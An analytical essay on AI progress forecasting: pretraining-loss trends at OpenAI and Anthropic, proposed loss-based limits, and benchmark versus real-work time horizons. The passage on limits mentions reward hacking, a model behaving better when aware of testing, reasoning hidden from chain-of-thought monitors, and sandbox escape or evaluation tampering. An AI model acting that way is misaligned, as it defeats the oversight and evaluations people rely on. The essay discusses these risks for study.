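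In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates for METR and fitted a trend with a breakpoint. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10.

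The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761. The difference equals about two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

The old rate averages an early drop with a near-standstill. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, although GPT-4.5 was an exception at 0.876. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, almost twice METR's earlier slope.

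### The unknown floor

The scaling law that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted had separate terms for model size and data. A simpler form uses effective compute alone:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is effective compute, and *A* and α are positive constants. *E* is again the floor, which is above zero because parts of any text, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, are unpredictable.

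If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.90, so the gap is 0.40. A fall of 0.022 a year closes 5.5% of that gap. When the loss reaches 0.78, the gap is 0.28, and closing 5.5% of it lowers the loss by 0.015 a year.

Differentiating the scaling law gives the growth rate of effective compute, *g*, which is the yearly rise in ln *C*:

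*g* = −(d*L*/d*t*) / (α · (*L* − *E*))

If effective compute grows steadily, no choice of *E*, *A* and α can make the loss fall faster over time. METR also points out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If the measurements are sound, either effective compute began growing faster or the relationship between compute and loss changed.

The size of the change depends on the floor. The table uses typical losses of 0.90 before the break and 0.78 after it. It also uses METR's slopes and the assumption that α stayed the same, so α cancels out of the ratio.

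| Assumed floor | Gap before | Gap after | Yearly fall expected at 0.78 with steady growth | Implied acceleration in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.019 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.015 | 10-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.011 | 14-fold |

All three floors are assumptions. The true floor must be below 0.732, since a model has reached that loss, and OpenAI expects to reach 0.68–0.70. The company says it does not know the floor, and that small falls in loss near the floor will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Holding α fixed is also a strong assumption. If newer training methods made loss respond twice as strongly to compute, the implied acceleration would be half as large.

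These are ratios of logarithmic growth rates, so an eightfold acceleration raises the annual growth factor to the eighth power. If effective compute grew 1.5× a year before the break, it would grow about 26× a year afterwards. If it grew 15× a year before the break, as in the first section's example, it would grow more than two billion-fold a year afterwards, which is not credible. So unless α or the measurement changed, effective compute for OpenAI's base models must have grown unusually slowly before 2026.

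### Why the loss fell faster

A long delay in pretraining could have produced both the slow period and the rapid fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticises METR for not including this explanation. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then quickly scaled up with unused computing power.

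The timing is plausible, since gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. gw calls the backlog the null hypothesis, or default explanation, but does not claim that it is definitely the cause.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation, mainly crediting long-term investments in research and compute, with automation playing a smaller part. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI knows much more about its training runs than METR or gw do, but it has not published a breakdown that outsiders could check.

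Pachocki expects AI to contribute more to pretraining soon. OpenAI's models had attempted open mathematics problems for over a year before they suddenly began producing major results, and he thinks a similarly sudden burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. The loss series provides no test of his prediction because, by OpenAI's account, AI has contributed little to it so far.

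The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that part of the acceleration could also be an artefact of the measurement. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing the tokenizer can raise a model's loss without making the model worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a different tokenizer from GPT-4o.

If the newer tokenizer raises the loss by 5% and OpenAI's figures do not correct for this, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.956 with the newer tokenizer instead of 0.91. The loss would then have fallen about 0.045 more before 2026, or 0.015 more a year over three years, which would cut METR's ratio from 7.1 to about 4. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

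The test data are another possible source of error. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their general ability improved. OpenAI similarly warns that predicting code is a poor test of its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

Changes in training data are too important to ignore. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while better models raised it 3.7-fold. They used benchmark scores because loss on a fixed dataset is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

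These explanations lead to different forecasts. OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70. The table projects loss linearly at three rates, starting from the internal model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

| Yearly fall in loss | Basis | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's slope since February 2026 | Early 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.04 | Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn 2027 | Early 2028 |
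| 0.022 | METR's slope before February 2026 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the middle row is probably the best guide to what happens once the backlog runs out, because its average includes both the delay and the catch-up. If OpenAI has instead found a lasting way to improve pretraining faster, the first row is the better guide.

A floor close to the target would delay all these dates. With a floor of 0.65 and effective compute growing as fast as it did after the break, the loss would fall at a rate of 0.156 per year when it was at 0.78, but only 0.036 per year when it reached 0.68. A slowdown during 2027 would therefore not prove the backlog explanation right.

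### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The table lists the values that 机器之心 reports for some of Anthropic's models, with their scores on AECI, the company's capability index.

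| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
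| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes depends on the unreleased models. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Among released models alone, it fell by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, about 1.1 times the rate before Mythos Preview.

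Comparing an unreleased model with a released one also exaggerates the change, because companies often finish a model months before releasing it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held Mythos back from February to June. Dating Mythos Preview to February would reduce the ratio that includes internal models from 2.1 to about 1.5. These are rough calculations from a handful of points.

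Even the highest of these ratios is far below OpenAI's 7.1, which comes from released models only. The difference supports the backlog explanation. Anthropic's loss stayed flat for only eight months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with two years for OpenAI, so Anthropic had less to catch up on. If AI had suddenly made pretraining research much faster across the industry, Anthropic's released models should have shown a larger change too. A smaller effect is still possible, and the internal models may be an early sign of one.

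Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. In the scaling law, that means effective compute rose mainly because algorithms became more efficient.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on the size of the largest training run would leave out most of that compute.

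### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its base. Anthropic's AECI scores for several of OpenAI's models illustrate this.

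| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

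Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and a forecaster watching only the loss would have missed all of that gain. At the same ratio of points to loss, 22 points correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, which would have taken almost three years at OpenAI's old pace.

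In 2026, a forecaster could have made the opposite error and greatly overestimated progress by multiplying the growth of capability by seven because loss was falling seven times as fast. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's best AECI score among these models rose about 24 points a year while the loss barely moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the score rose about 17 points a year, although the loss fell by 0.141. According to 机器之心, METR also found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to match the one in loss.

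Loss predicts AECI scores better over a few months at one company. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.013 and its AECI score rose by 9.5 points. Extending that relationship to the November internal model's loss of 0.225 predicts a score of about 188, close to the measured 186.3. Reinforcement learning probably contributed to both gains, and the forecast works only if it continues to add about as many points for a given fall in loss.

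Even then, small differences in loss don't reliably predict differences in capability. Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than the August internal model despite having a higher loss. The three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 gained 10.5 points at the same loss, so a line relating loss to capability could not have predicted their improvement. A forecast that uses loss needs a separate estimate of how much capability post-training adds, and that amount changes over time.

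### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the series mainly to support a proposal for limiting AI development. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. The condition for crossing a limit would be concrete, such as developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). He also wants developers to have agreed on how to test models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and how to challenge the safety case for them, by the time anyone first uses such models.

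Loss has some advantages for this purpose. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it has remained informative while one benchmark after another has become too easy for models. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better pretraining, so a limit on loss might apply before anyone knows which abilities to test for.

Kaplan's examples show how such a limit could fail. In early 2025, a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A limit that also blocked o3 would have blocked GPT-4o too, unless it distinguished between losses of 0.904 and 0.902.

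Developers could also make their loss look worse to stay above a limit. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing if reinforcement learning could restore the final model's performance. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which Kaplan thinks auditors could detect more easily.

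Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended task. Among four recent Claude models post-trained at about the same time, those with larger base models did better in automated tests of misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

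This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this problem but expects monitors to improve with the models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he thinks better monitors could catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

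Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model and its use in research. These include a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still oversee. This combination would have covered the rise from GPT-4o to o3, which a limit on loss alone would have missed. But companies would have to agree on several thresholds, and AI's effect on research speed is uncertain even with access to confidential data, as the last section showed.

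Comparing companies is an easier problem. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures. Where tokenizers differ, companies could report loss per byte instead of per token. They would still need shared test data that did not favour one company's training data.

Amodei has also proposed delays that do not depend on a loss threshold. Anthropic says it has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the original start date or see when the run begins, and that Anthropic decides which work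 counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could test unreleased models directly. However, a fixed delay would not stop developers from searching for better training methods. Lorica notes that they could also do this during a pretraining limit, so some of the delayed progress could arrive quickly once the limit was lifted.

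## Checking benchmark trends against real work

A trend can fit well and continue to hold even when it tracks a poor proxy for what people want to forecast. METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with checkable answers, but the forecasts based on these measurements are mostly about the everyday work of AI researchers. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He concluded that the forecasts greatly overstate both the length of the tasks AI can do and how fast that length is growing.

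### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon for research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also estimates benchmark horizons from ECI scores, with the horizon doubling about every five points. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, or 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

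The OpenAI data come from two reports. In the first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

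OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers tasks that agents attempt on their own. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's time horizon upwards because some tasks are ambiguous or impossible and some failures come from faulty tools.

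*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, includes a similar chart, but only for a single period, so it gives a level and no growth rate. The report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

### Constant and growing discounts

The discount is the benchmark horizon divided by the horizon on real work. If the discount stays constant, the horizon on real work follows the same trend as the benchmark horizon but reaches every target later by the same amount. This delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the discount. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold discount means a delay of 4 × 3.32, or about 13 months, and Naam's 33-fold discount means a delay of about 20 months.

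A growing discount also lowers the slope. If the benchmark horizon doubles every *T* months and the discount doubles every *U* months, the real horizon doubles every 1/(1/*T* − 1/*U*) months. The table assumes a benchmark horizon of 40 hours that doubles every four months and a real horizon of four hours.

| Discount | Real doubling time | Wait for one-month tasks (167 hours) | Wait for one-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
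|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months | 23 months |
| Tenfold, constant | 4 months | 22 months | 36 months |
| Tenfold now, doubling every year | 6 months | 32 months | 54 months |
| Tenfold now, doubling every six months | 12 months | 65 months | 108 months |

Even a constant 100-fold discount for the gap between benchmarks and real work delays forecasts by only about 27 months, so a large gap isn't by itself a strong argument for long timelines. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing.

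### Growth during 2026

According to Naam, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Horizons would have grown 2.2-fold in those four months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and 2.6-fold in the accelerating case of the original *AI 2027* timelines model. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI supports the METR rate. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November data. At five points per doubling, horizons should double every 3.7 months.

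OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The values in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to the two task ranges, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths. For OpenAI, the last column is calculated by assuming steady growth between those months.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth over seven months | Growth over four months, June–October |
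|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× | 1.7× |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| METR's trend, doubling every 3.6 months | – | – | 3.8× | 2.2× |
| *AI 2027* model, accelerating case | – | – | 4.8× | 2.6× |

Both OpenAI horizons grew more slowly than the forecasts, which supports Naam, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the success threshold. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, so the discount doubled about once a year. At 80%, the horizon barely grew, and the discount doubled every four or five months.

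The two thresholds differ because success improved more on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter (*β* falls from 1.0 to 0.66). On a flatter curve, success reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths. The 80% horizon is a fragile estimate because it extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by less than a tenth. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore weak confirmation. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have historically grown at almost the same rate.

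The series also spans only four months, little more than one doubling at METR's rate. Combining the two OpenAI reports would make it longer, but OpenAI changed its method between them.

### Which tasks researchers delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. If monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of the tasks in one length range and replaced inference and serving code, the success rate would rise by 11 points even if the agents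 did not improve. That is almost half of the gain that OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks.

The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If they hand over harder problems within each length range as soon as the agents can manage the easy ones, the success rate will understate the improvement. Both changes probably happened in 2026, and which was larger can't be determined from the published rates.

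Real work can also include tasks that no agent could complete. METR removes faulty tasks from its set where it finds them, but a busy researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible request. With *β* at 1, the 80% horizon halves if 10% of tasks are impossible and falls tenfold if 18% are, because the agent then has to succeed at almost all the others. If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, the horizon is reduced by a constant factor. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he finds that the uncertainty in it does not change his overall conclusions.

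### Two definitions of task length

METR times people who are new to the project. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect how fast their own staff work, this difference alone could reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to three- or fourfold. The reports are too imprecise about whose time they estimate to settle this.

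Benchmark tasks also tend to be less messy than real work. METR scored its original tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the main task sets averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. However, these figures bear on how large the gap between benchmarks and real work is, not on whether it is growing. METR found fairly consistent results across its messier and tidier tasks, which fits a constant discount better than a growing one, though none of its tasks was very messy.

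Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project seems to have replied to Naam directly, but Kwa had already made part of his argument in a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026). Kwa points out that companies train their models heavily on tasks a computer can grade, so METR's gradable tasks will overestimate real performance unless they are more realistic than the companies' training environments. Training on such tasks has expanded quickly, which is a reason to expect the discount to grow. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap between benchmark and real performance, and that *AI 2027* expected one.

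Agents with a short 80% horizon can also have a large effect on research. An agent that fails half the time can still save work if checking its output is quick. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Forecasting how fast AI speeds up research may therefore require a different measure from forecasting when AI can work unattended, and Naam's data are mainly relevant to the second.

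A company could find out whether the discount is growing by saving a random sample of delegated tasks each quarter, running old and new models on all the saved tasks, and having the same people judge the results. This would hold the mix of tasks fixed, which neither of OpenAI's reports does.

### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Benchmark scores can need discounting even when the tasks are real, because of how the benchmark defines success. SWE-bench Verified takes programming problems from public projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one. The projects were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of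 AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also reject some good changes, so METR adjusted for this using their decisions on human-written code. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Some of the rejected changes were poorly written or broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

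If an agent scores 60% on the tests but maintainers would accept only 30% of its solutions, its horizon measured by maintainer acceptance is about a quarter as long (with *β* at 0.86). If the horizon doubles every four months, a constant discount of that size delays reaching any given horizon by about eight months. The study also found weaker evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, which would make the discount grow.

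METR doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit. The agents had no chance to revise their changes after a maintainer's comments, as a human developer normally would. They also dated from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025, so the study doesn't measure current models. Developers now accept far more AI-written code, as the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic shows, but agents there get feedback and people can fix their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work AI agents appeared to have finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

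### Counting public discoveries

Another way to check a benchmark trend is to count what people and AI systems produce. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of an existing algorithm, whether or not AI had helped. The counts therefore include gains from AI assisting people as well as from AI working alone. They plotted each series over time and looked for a change of slope, marking January 2026 as a date when AI's effect might become visible.

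Human Progress' *Public Cyber Vulnerability Discoveries Have Accelerated Sharply* quotes METR's summary that discoveries of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimisations showed no dramatic change. A forecaster who applied one benchmark trend to all three fields would have been wrong about at least one of them. Optimisation is the closest of the three to the research that improves AI, so the lack of dramatic change there is some evidence against rapid feedback. But companies have strong reasons to keep such improvements secret, and METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are making discoveries they don't disclose.

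AI agents collected and analysed all the data behind these counts, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its checks. Minor and serious flaws count equally. The counts also rise when people search more, and cheap agents make it worthwhile to search code that nobody would have paid an expert to examine. The number of vulnerabilities found could therefore rise much faster than the agents' skill at finding them.

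The mathematics result is already out of date, because OpenAI's models began producing major results in the autumn, after the study came out. Most of their attempts in the preceding year failed, so a count of their results would have barely risen even though the models were improving. A flat series for optimisations in August is therefore weak evidence about 2027.
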